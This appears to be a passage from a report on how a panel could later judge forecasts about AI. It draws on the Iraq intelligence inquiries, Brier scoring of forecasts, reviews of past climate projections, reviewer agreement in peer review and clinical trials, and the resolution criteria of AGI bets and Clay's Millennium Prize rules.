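|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | Prime Minister Tony Blair | President George W. Bush | Prime Minister Gordon Brown |
| Members | Five: two former officials, a retired military chief and two members of parliament | Nine, including judges, former officials, university leaders and a serving senator | Five: a former official, a former diplomat, two historians and a member of the House of Lords |
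| Time taken | Five months | About a year | Seven years |
| Evidence | Secret files and private interviews | Thousands of documents and hundreds of interviews | More than 150,000 documents and about 150 witnesses, many in public |
| How people could answer criticism | In private evidence | In interviews | In evidence, and by responding to draft criticisms |

Butler's committee had to examine the accuracy of the intelligence and explain any differences between it and what investigators found after the war. It traced claims from the original sources through the government's Joint Intelligence Committee to the public dossier of September 2002, which let it find where each mistake had entered. Several sources had proved unreliable or doubtful, but the Joint Intelligence Committee had generally reported their claims accurately. The dossier left out important warnings about how thin the evidence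 was.

Stinson's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the review found "serious flaws" in the intelligence. According to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004), the review found no deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the dossier. The Acronym Institute adds that the review treated any blame as collective and said the intelligence committee's chairman should still become head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. A panel on AI could similarly judge a forecast poor without finding anyone dishonest.

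The American WMD Commission (2005) was blunter, telling Bush in its letter that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It attributed this mainly to the agencies collecting too little good information, making serious errors in analysing it, and failing to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The commission also criticised how the analysts had reached and presented their judgments, and did not treat the wrong answer alone as proof of bad work. That is a fairer standard for people who did not know the outcome.

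*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) gives an example of the presentation problem. The opening section of the main US estimate in 2002 had 42 paragraphs supporting the view that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Doubts about the nuclear programme appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end. Readers were unlikely to miss these doubts but could easily conclude that they mattered little.

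PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* describes the commission's report as covering successes as well as failures in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya. This gave the members something to compare Iraq with, although a few chosen cases can't show how often the agencies were right. Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. It therefore could not fully answer whether the government had made weak evidence sound stronger.

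The Iraq Inquiry could also examine the government's decisions. It concluded that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the evidence did not justify. It rejected Blair's argument that the difficulties after the invasion could not have been known in advance. Hindsight was not required, it said, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq before the war. The Inquiry also found that neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had properly examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. The Senior Review Panel had found much the same failure in the estimates on Iran.

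Searching for warnings written before an event is a useful check on hindsight, but it can mislead because a government produces so many documents that a determined reader can find a warning of almost anything. To judge whether officials should have acted on one, a panel needs to know how many equally serious warnings were about events that never happened. A panel reviewing an AI catastrophe would have the same problem if it searched a company's messages only for predictions of that catastrophe.

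The Inquiry's procedure for replies was the most thorough of the three. It sent people the draft passages that criticised them and considered their responses before publishing. Such responses can correct factual errors and alert the judges to evidence they have missed. The procedure also contributed to a delay that frustrated the families of soldiers killed in the war. A panel on AI should set a deadline for replies so that one person can't hold up the verdict indefinitely.

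### Scoring many estimates instead

Scoring a large number of estimates avoids the problem of studying only notorious failures. Abbot Smith, who worked on US estimates for many years, thought this was impossible to do properly. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), he estimated that someone would have to check about 25,000 judgments. Many were conditional or used words such as "probably". Others were so easy that he compared the resulting average to a professional baseball team's average against amateurs. When US officials tried to keep a tally for a year in the 1970s, half of the predicted events never resolved.

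A simple tally of hits also encourages overconfidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks there is a 60% chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will still be in power at the end of the year. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect 0.6 points for claiming certainty that he will stay, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for reporting her honest 60%. The Brier score removes this incentive, giving her an expected penalty of 0.24 for an honest 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

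Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that proper scoring is feasible. They scored 1,514 forecasts from reports by a Canadian government unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.07. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored about 0.24. The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

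The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. They needed to express less doubt, although a reader of the Iraq inquiries would probably advise analysts to express more. Both findings can be correct, because analysts who are usually underconfident can still be badly overconfident about one country.

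Analysts with a good average score can still miss sudden changes. CIA analyst Bobby W. (2019), reflecting on forecasting in *The Limits of Prediction*, notes that estimates do well when trends continue and that breaks from the norm are harder to predict. If 95% of a unit's questions are about trends that continue, the unit could miss every break and still be right 95% of the time. Organisers of an AI panel should therefore decide in advance what counts as a major change and report results for those changes separately.

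Scoring becomes less reliable when forecasts are written in words instead of numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports read them and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates.

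Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes that this shows the market was more accurate. The study's readers gave their own forecasts before interpreting the reports, so their opinions could have affected their interpretations. If a report's writer used "likely" to mean 85% and a reader took it to mean 70%, that difference would add 0.15 to the measured error if the event happened, which is more than the market's average advantage. Asking AI forecasters for numerical probabilities in 2026 would save a panel in 2040 from guessing what they meant.

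### How climate scientists separated two kinds of error

The WMD Commission could distinguish poor information from poor analysis, but it could not say how much each had contributed to the wrong answer. Climate scientists can separate the sources of a projection's error more precisely. A climate model starts with assumptions about forcing, the combined effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the planet's energy balance, and calculates how much the planet will warm. Someone who made a projection in 1980 had to guess how much coal and oil people would burn, because they could not work that out from any understanding of the atmosphere.

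In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 10 of the 17 were consistent with observed warming. When they instead compared warming per unit of forcing, which largely removed the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions, 14 were consistent with observations.

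Some algebra shows why the second comparison works. Let F be the actual increase in forcing and r the actual warming per unit of forcing. Let F′ and r′ be the values in the old projection. The error in projected warming is then:

r′F′ − rF = r(F′ − F) + F(r′ − r) + (r′ − r)(F′ − F)

The first term comes from error in the assumed forcing and the second from error in the model. The third appears only when both are wrong. Suppose a projection assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 units and that each unit would cause 0.5°C of warming, or 0.75°C in total. If forcing actually rose by 1 unit and the planet warmed by 0.5°C, the projection was 50% too high. Since r′ and r are both 0.5, the whole error came from the assumed forcing.

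A well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues is a similar case. Their middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 50%, mainly because they overestimated future levels of methane and of the industrial gases that an international treaty soon restricted. The relationship between forcing and warming in their model was consistent with observations. But a government that planned for the projected warming would still have expected too much, so comparing projected with observed warming is useful too.

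A projection counted as consistent if its difference from observations fell within the statistical uncertainty, so a short or noisy record made the test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also corrected for forcing rather than directly for emissions. If a scientist predicted emissions correctly but overestimated how much carbon dioxide would stay in the air, the correction would also remove the effect of that mistake. Reviewers have to decide which quantities count as inputs and which as part of the model, and that choice can change the verdict.

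The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reviewed its own earlier reports in *Climate Change 2021*. It found that earlier temperature projections were broadly consistent with later observations, especially after allowing for differences in forcing. The IPCC was partly judging itself, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison because the projections and temperature records are public. Hausfather and colleagues had already made a similar comparison for the IPCC's first four reports.

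### When errors cancel

Sea-level projections are harder to review because several processes contribute to the total. Seawater expands as it warms, and glaciers and ice sheets add water. In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with the rise that followed. The middle projection was almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose about 9 cm.

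The IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 cm too low, but it had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm. These errors partly cancelled, but they may not continue to, because ice sheets could lose mass much faster later this century. Someone who checked only the total would have had too much confidence in the model.

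The result also depends on which projection the reviewers choose. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that sea level had risen by 3.2 mm a year since 1993, whereas the IPCC's later best estimate had been 2.0 mm. Wang, Church and colleagues (2021) found good agreement between more recent projections and observations from 2007 to 2018. The newer projections may be better, but a mistaken model also has less time to diverge from observations in 11 years. A panel on AI should therefore review forecasts made in several different years and set the comparison period in advance.

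### Separating the errors in an AI forecast

AI forecasters also combine assumptions about inputs, such as computing power, investment and the number of researchers, with a model of how these become capabilities. For example, a forecaster might assume that developers will use 1,000 times as much computing power by 2032, and that each tenfold increase will quadruple the length of the tasks AI can complete.

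Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person 8 hours when three forecasters make their predictions. By 2032, computing power has grown 100-fold and AI can do tasks that take 128 hours:

| Forecaster | Assumed growth in computing power | Assumed effect of each tenfold increase | Forecast | Forecast rerun with actual computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000-fold | Task length × 4 | 512 hours | 128 hours |
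| B | 100-fold | Task length × 8 | 512 hours | 512 hours |
| C | 10,000-fold | Task length × 2 | 128 hours | 32 hours |

A and B made the same forecast and would get the same score. But A understood how computing power affects capabilities and overestimated how much developers would use, while B did the opposite. A panel asked whose model to trust next time should prefer A's. C's forecast was exactly right only because two large mistakes cancelled each other out. The errors in the sea-level projection also partly cancelled out.

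To let the panel make this comparison, forecasters should record their assumed inputs along with the headline forecast and save their model in a form that someone else can run. If a forecast is based on judgment, they could give separate answers for several levels of computing power. A forecaster who waits until 2040 to do this could blame the inputs for any error, much as the experts Tetlock studied used near misses to defend their theories.

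The separation will be less clean for AI than for climate. Over a few decades, warming has little effect on how much fuel people burn, but AI capabilities strongly affect investment. If a forecaster overestimates capabilities and disappointed investors spend less, computing power will also be lower than she forecast. A panel that reruns her forecast with the actual computing power would then excuse her for a consequence of her own mistake. AI systems that do research can also speed up later progress, so a saved model should include this effect if the forecaster expected it.

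Climate scientists also have well-tested physics linking forcing to warming, while no equally reliable law links computing power to the ability to do a lawyer's job. Even if A's model fitted the years to 2032, the panel might still have little reason to trust its projections to 2040. It should test the model on several capabilities and dates before drawing a strong conclusion.

Government policy is another input, and a forecast can change it. In 1961, the reviewers of US estimates on India noticed that some predictions might have been good when made but failed because the United States later changed its policy, perhaps in response to an estimate. The same could happen to the AI company that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. If its warning leads to strict safety rules, the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about the original estimate. The company should state which safeguards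 its estimate assumes and ideally give a second probability for the case where governments require stronger ones.

Correcting for inputs can be unfair to the people who used the forecast. An AI company largely controls its own spending, so a panel should expect it to predict that spending better than outsiders can. A school that stopped teaching programming because it believed A's forecast of 512 hours would gain little from learning that her model was sound. The panel should publish both the original and corrected errors, as Hausfather and colleagues did with their two counts.

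The panel should also correct the successful forecasts. If it investigated only those that missed, it would examine A and B and never discover that C's model was wrong by a factor of four.

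## How far judges agree, and how many are needed

Ray Kurzweil's marks for his predictions about 2009 depended heavily on who was grading. He published the predictions in 1999 and later reviewed 108 of them himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% combined. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, nine volunteers recruited online chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their assessments, and a group from a volunteering site called Youtopia did so in 30%.

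Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, which may explain part of the gap between them, but the two volunteer groups used almost the same list. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* explains that Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, each in a different random order. The nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale. The Youtopia group made 204, but its members chose which statements to judge and could add a second opinion beside someone else's. One reader thought these paired opinions agreed more closely than the nine volunteers' did, perhaps because people who see an earlier answer tend to stay close to it.

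In a later exercise, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of the grades for each statement averaged 0.97. Evenly spread grades would give 1.4, so the volunteers agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false.

Noise is variation between judges who assess the same case, while bias is an error they share. Fifty more volunteers from the same website would have given Armstrong a more precise average, but they couldn't have shown whether the volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions too harshly or Kurzweil graded his own too generously.

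### Two committees, the same papers

Inter-rater reliability is easiest to measure when separate groups judge the same cases. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

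| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. This sounds respectable, but both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have accepted 6.9% of papers and both would have rejected 54.5%, for a total agreement of 61.3%. The statistic kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

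κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two committees' kappa is (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Chance would have given 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. The 882 include 118 withdrawn papers, which count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

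Agreement was weakest on the highest honours. One committee would have given 29 papers a talk or special mention and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the people in charge of the split decisions why the committees had disagreed. They called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7%.

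According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these two experiments are still the only direct measurements of their kind. Huang used public scores to estimate that 20–25% of decisions at another conference, ICLR, would change if it replaced its reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence went further and split each score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the judgment of the paper that all reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Correcting for generous and harsh reviewers removes only about 9% of the variation, and the rest is roughly half shared judgment and half personal opinion.

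Even the shared half may not measure quality, because f also includes any bias that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by accepting papers with long reference lists. Using citations seven years later as a crude measure of influence, they found no significant link between accepted papers' scores and their influence. Low scores did predict which rejected papers would have little influence.

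### Agreement on facts and on blame

Much like a panel, physicians who review hospital records read a file and decide what happened. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital and asked whether medical care was the cause. The median kappa between two reviewers was 0.26. The strictest reviewer blamed medical care in 68% of cases and the most lenient in 7%. Experience did not explain the differences, and the 30 reviewers never unanimously blamed medical care for a case.

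A committee can also disagree with its own earlier verdicts. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a Dutch hospital committee to judge 50 of its old cases again without seeing its original verdicts. Kappa was 0.64 on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only 0.32 on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. When a different specialist presented the case the second time, kappa on preventability was 0.03. That figure comes from very few cases, but it suggests that whoever summarises the evidence can have a lot of influence on the verdict.

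*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports a similar contrast. Central reviewers and local doctors agreed well on the broad cause of a death (kappa 0.79), but poorly on whether a treatment had caused a serious medical problem (kappa 0.31). Judges probably agree more easily on what happened than on why it happened or who should have prevented it. A probability verdict on AI is more like the questions of why or who, so organisers should expect it to be noisier than an event verdict.

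In large clinical trials, local doctors report events such as heart attacks, and a central committee decides which reports count. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital stays for heart failure. In most of the trials, the later death rate was about the same for patients whose reports the committee rejected as for those whose reports it confirmed. In the PARADIGM-HF trial, the rates were 36.4% and 36.7%. Some rejected cases may have been real but poorly documented, so a strict panel is not necessarily more accurate than the people it overrules.

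The committees that review reported outcomes in clinical trials rarely change what a trial finds. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* reports that the committee in the ADVANCE trial confirmed the reports for only 85% of 2,443 patients, yet the estimated benefit of lowering blood pressure moved only from 8% to 9%. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a review of 47 trials that found no difference, on average, between committees' results and local doctors'. This should not reassure a panel on AI, because similar mistakes in a trial's two groups of patients don't change which treatment looks better, while a panel giving a single verdict has no second group to compare.

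### How many judges

Averaging several judges reduces noise. Let S be the variance that judges share and N the variance of each judge's own opinion. One judge's reliability is r = S/(S + N). The average of k independent judges keeps all of S but reduces the noise to N/k, so its reliability is S/(S + N/k). Written in terms of r, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the correlation to expect between the averages of two such panels over many cases. If a single judge's reliability is 0.4, three judges give (3 × 0.4)/(1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67, and five give 0.77. The table shows other combinations:

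| Reliability of one judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 15 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The top row may be realistic for difficult judgments. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from several sources, although another study found 0.80. If one judge's reliability is 0.2, a panel needs 16 judges to reach 0.8, compared with six if it is 0.4.

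*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of English hospitals, reports a reliability of 0.131 for a single review's count of treatment errors and 0.883 for the average across a hospital trust. The formula gives the same increase for an average of 50 reviews. A trust can get its 50 reviews from many patients' records, but a panel with one AI question would need 50 judges. Organisers also can't estimate r from a single question, so they would need a set of practice questions, such as the resolved short-term ones that could be used to check the judges for bias.

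For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent calculation is the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose five independent judges are each right 80% of the time. All five are right 33% of the time, exactly four 41% and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. Three judges would reach 90% and nine would reach 98%. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) concludes from simulations that trials generally gain little from using more than three adjudicators.

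When each judge is usually wrong, adding more judges makes the majority verdict less accurate. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

### Shared training and shared sources

Judges with the same training or sources may share mistakes, as the AI models in Kota's study did. Suppose that on half of all questions every judge relies on one source, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently:

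| Judges | Majority right if always independent | Majority right with a shared source on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 94% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 89% |

With the shared source, no number of judges can raise accuracy above 90%. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated trials with assessors who were wrong 20% of the time. When the assessors' verdicts were weakly correlated (0.10), using three assessors instead of one raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9%. At a correlation of 0.90, the chance rose from 39.6% to 39.7%.

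Averages have the same weakness, and the Spearman–Brown formula doesn't account for it because shared mistakes count as agreement. Suppose that 25% of the variation in one judge's scores reflects the truth, 15% reflects errors common to everyone with the same training, and 60% is personal opinion. Any two judges will correlate at 0.4, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for five judges. But only 48% of the variation in their average reflects the truth (0.25/0.52), and even a thousand judges could not raise this above 63%.

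The 2014 NeurIPS scores may show something similar. Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply a reliability of about 0.50 for one reviewer, so the averages of two groups of three should have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have moved their scores toward one another, which the model would count as shared quality. Huang describes this problem in the ICLR data. Unanimity can mislead readers too, since in 2021 both NeurIPS committees were unanimous on 24 papers but reached opposite decisions.

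Organisers can reduce these shared errors by choosing judges with different training and having them look for evidence separately. Kahan and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for trials when nobody knows whether local or central assessors are more accurate. In their simulations, using one local and two central assessors worked well in a range of conditions. For AI milestones, a panel could combine researchers who build the systems with people who do the work the systems are supposed to match.

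### Voting and discussion

Trial committees usually collect independent votes first and talk only if they disagree. In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, two members independently judged each possible blocked artery. If they disagreed, a third heart specialist reviewed the case, and any still unresolved went to a meeting. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes-or-no cases, so adding a third only when they disagree gives the accuracy of three judges with an average of 2.3 per case.

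Kahan and colleagues recommend choosing between independent voting and a group decision according to which is likely to produce fewer errors. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also let a dominant member decide for everyone. Organisers will rarely know beforehand which method is better, so it is sensible to collect private votes before any discussion. This also preserves a record of the original disagreement.

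Structured scoring has more mixed support. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes a day of training, written guidance and a standard form for reviewers of English hospital deaths, and cites earlier evidence that such steps improve reliability. But the physicians in Forster and colleagues' study agreed poorly despite standard training and a six-point scale. In *APRES* (2026), AI review committees using a fixed set of scoring criteria were more consistent than human committees, but part of that comparison involved running the same model twice, which can't show whether the model repeats its mistakes.

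Judges agree more, sometimes much more, when they discuss cases and then vote again. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three pairs of reviewers had kappas of 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated cases again. But this agreement can be misleading. In an experiment that Klein and colleagues cite, thirteen physicians discussed hospital records in pairs, and each pair mostly settled on its own answer. Reliability on whether care had caused the problem rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between members of different pairs.

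The 2021 NeurIPS results fit this pattern. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Disproportionate influence from the first speaker may not be the main problem, since Huang cites a large randomised trial that found no evidence of it.

Discussion is still useful when one judge has found something that the others missed. In some of the split NeurIPS decisions, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, and the other had not. A panel on AI could therefore vote privately, exchange evidence, and vote privately again. If the question is important enough, organisers should appoint two panels that don't communicate until both have finished, because only by comparing panels can they tell whether discussion brought the judges closer to an answer that others would also reach.

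Requiring a supermajority for "yes" makes false "yes" verdicts rarer but causes the panel to miss more real events. With five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, a simple majority wrongly decides that an event happened about 6% of the time and misses a real one equally often. If a "yes" needs four votes, false "yes" verdicts fall to 0.7%, but the panel misses 26% of real events. Reviewing only the "yes" verdicts a second time has a similar effect. Organisers who want a high threshold should therefore apply it to both answers, as UMA does with its 65% rule, and let the panel return "undecided" when neither side reaches it.

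Forster and colleagues calculated how many votes a panel needs for it to be at least 95% likely that medical care caused a patient's problem. A panel of three needs all three votes, a panel of five needs four, and a panel of fifteen needs eight. A larger panel can accept a smaller majority, provided its members make independent mistakes.

### Reporting a split verdict

A vote of three to two does not mean that there is a 60% chance of "yes". The probability depends on how often judges make each kind of mistake and how common such events are. Forster and colleagues estimated that an average reviewer recognised 64% of the cases that medical care had caused and correctly cleared 83% of the others. They also estimated that medical care had caused about 46% of all the cases. Using Bayes' rule, five such reviewers' votes would mean roughly this:

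| Votes for "yes" out of five | Probability that "yes" is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 99% |

With only two votes, a case is about as likely to be real as not, because these reviewers miss many real cases but raise fewer false alarms. If only 5% of cases were real, three votes would imply a probability of about 35% instead of 90%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Forster and colleagues had no independent record of which cases were real, so they inferred the reviewers' accuracy from their pattern of agreement and could not have detected an error that all 30 shared.

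The panel can carry its uncertainty into forecasters' scores. If v is the probability that the event happened and p is the forecast, the expected Brier score is:

v(1 − p)² + (1 − v)p²

Suppose the panel is 90% sure that human-level AI arrived by 2040 (v = 0.9). A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49, or 0.130, and one who said 95% scores 0.093. If the panel had simply answered "yes", they would have scored 0.090 and 0.0025, so allowing for the panel's doubt reduces the gap by more than half. If the panel were only 80% sure, the scores would be 0.170 and 0.183, and the more cautious forecaster would win. Organisers should therefore publish the votes from before and after discussion, and show how the ranking changes over a plausible range of v.

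When the verdict is a probability, a panel should publish each judge's estimate. Suppose five judges estimate that the evidence in 2026 justified a 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% chance of catastrophe. Their average is 8%, which is closer to a rival's forecast of 10% than to the company's 5%. But two judges were closer to the company, and the average has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. An average below 7.5% would have been closer to the company's forecast, so another panel drawn from the same pool could easily have reversed the ranking.

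## How much to write down: criteria and instructions for ambiguous AI milestones

Judges with the same evidence may disagree because they read the question differently. Organisers can write detailed criteria so that forecasters know what they are predicting, but a system may then meet every condition without achieving what the question was meant to ask about. If organisers leave more to the judges' discretion, forecasters also have to predict how the judges will interpret the question. Most panels need both detailed criteria and some discretion, and it is difficult to choose which points to settle in advance.

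A good test case is the LEAP question that asks for the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Dan Mayland, who co-wrote the LEAP research, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when Clay considers it solved, and that Clay waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert gave about 20% for 2030.

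In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Clay can't recognise either result by the end of 2027 without changing its rules. Mayland's 2% forecast will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004 if the question is judged by Clay's decision, but 0.96, close to the worst possible, if it is judged by whether AI did the mathematics.

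### Four texts about AGI

The simplest approach is to ask whether a company claims to have reached the milestone. Metaculus administrators resolved the question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* as No. Claims are easy to check, but a company can make the answer Yes just by issuing a press release. A company may also have reasons to avoid the term "AGI", which once had legal consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

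Metaculus also asks for the date of AGI, with much more demanding criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on MMLU and on a collection of programming problems. It must be unified enough to, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car, so developers can't just bundle together four specialised programs. In June 2026 the combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters was December 2032. Forecasters know what to watch for, but the date depends on whichever condition AI meets last. Leading models already do well on MMLU, so the forecast may now depend mostly on when robots will be able to assemble the model car.

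Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, has proposed two sets of tasks. The first was a challenge to Elon Musk, who had said in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote that AI would have to do three of five tasks: explain films, answer questions about novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus offered $100,000, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when the article appeared and seems never to have accepted.

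In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet kept four of those tasks and added six others, such as writing legal briefs and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. They left out cooking because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

| | Metaculus AGI date | Marcus–Musk challenge | Marcus–Brundage bet |
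|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | All four tests | Three of five tasks | Eight of ten tasks |
| Physical work | Building a model car | Cooking | None |
| Who decides | Metaculus administrators | Not specified in the article | Judges whom both bettors accept |
| Cost limit | None | None | About $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks per task |
| Status | Open in June 2026 | No known bet | Runs until the end of 2027 |

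The judges of the second bet have "broad discretion". They can consult anyone, take months to decide, and consider how general the successful systems are. They will be giving a capability verdict, because they are supposed to find out whether the tasks were technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody had tried them.

That avoids penalising Brundage because a task has no commercial value, but it makes the result depend heavily on who the judges are. Suppose AI has an independent 90% chance of satisfying lenient judges on each task. It would then pass at least eight of the ten about 93% of the time. If stricter judges reduced the chance on each task to 80%, it would pass at least eight only about 68% of the time. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, which he would have with the lenient judges but not with the stricter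 ones.

Two reasonable judges could apply the terms very differently to the Riemann proof. Discoveries count only if AI makes them "with little or no human involvement", and Alpöge was closely involved. The proof-conversion task covers papers from the existing literature, but he and Claude converted their own new argument. A strict judge could give the proof no credit on either task, while a lenient one could treat it as excellent evidence for both. A very literal judge might also count it as bug-free code, since it has 1,700 times the required number of lines, though Marcus presumably meant ordinary software.

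### What Clay requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for a prize. The solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute or another outlet that Clay approves. At least two years must then pass. The solution must also gain general acceptance among mathematicians and answer the problem as stated in Clay's official description. Clay judges acceptance from signs such as independent publications, conferences and awards.

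If Clay then thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. Clay makes the final decision and does not have to explain it. It can keep records of its deliberations private for 50 years. It can also change the rules at any time, so forecasters have to predict rule changes too.

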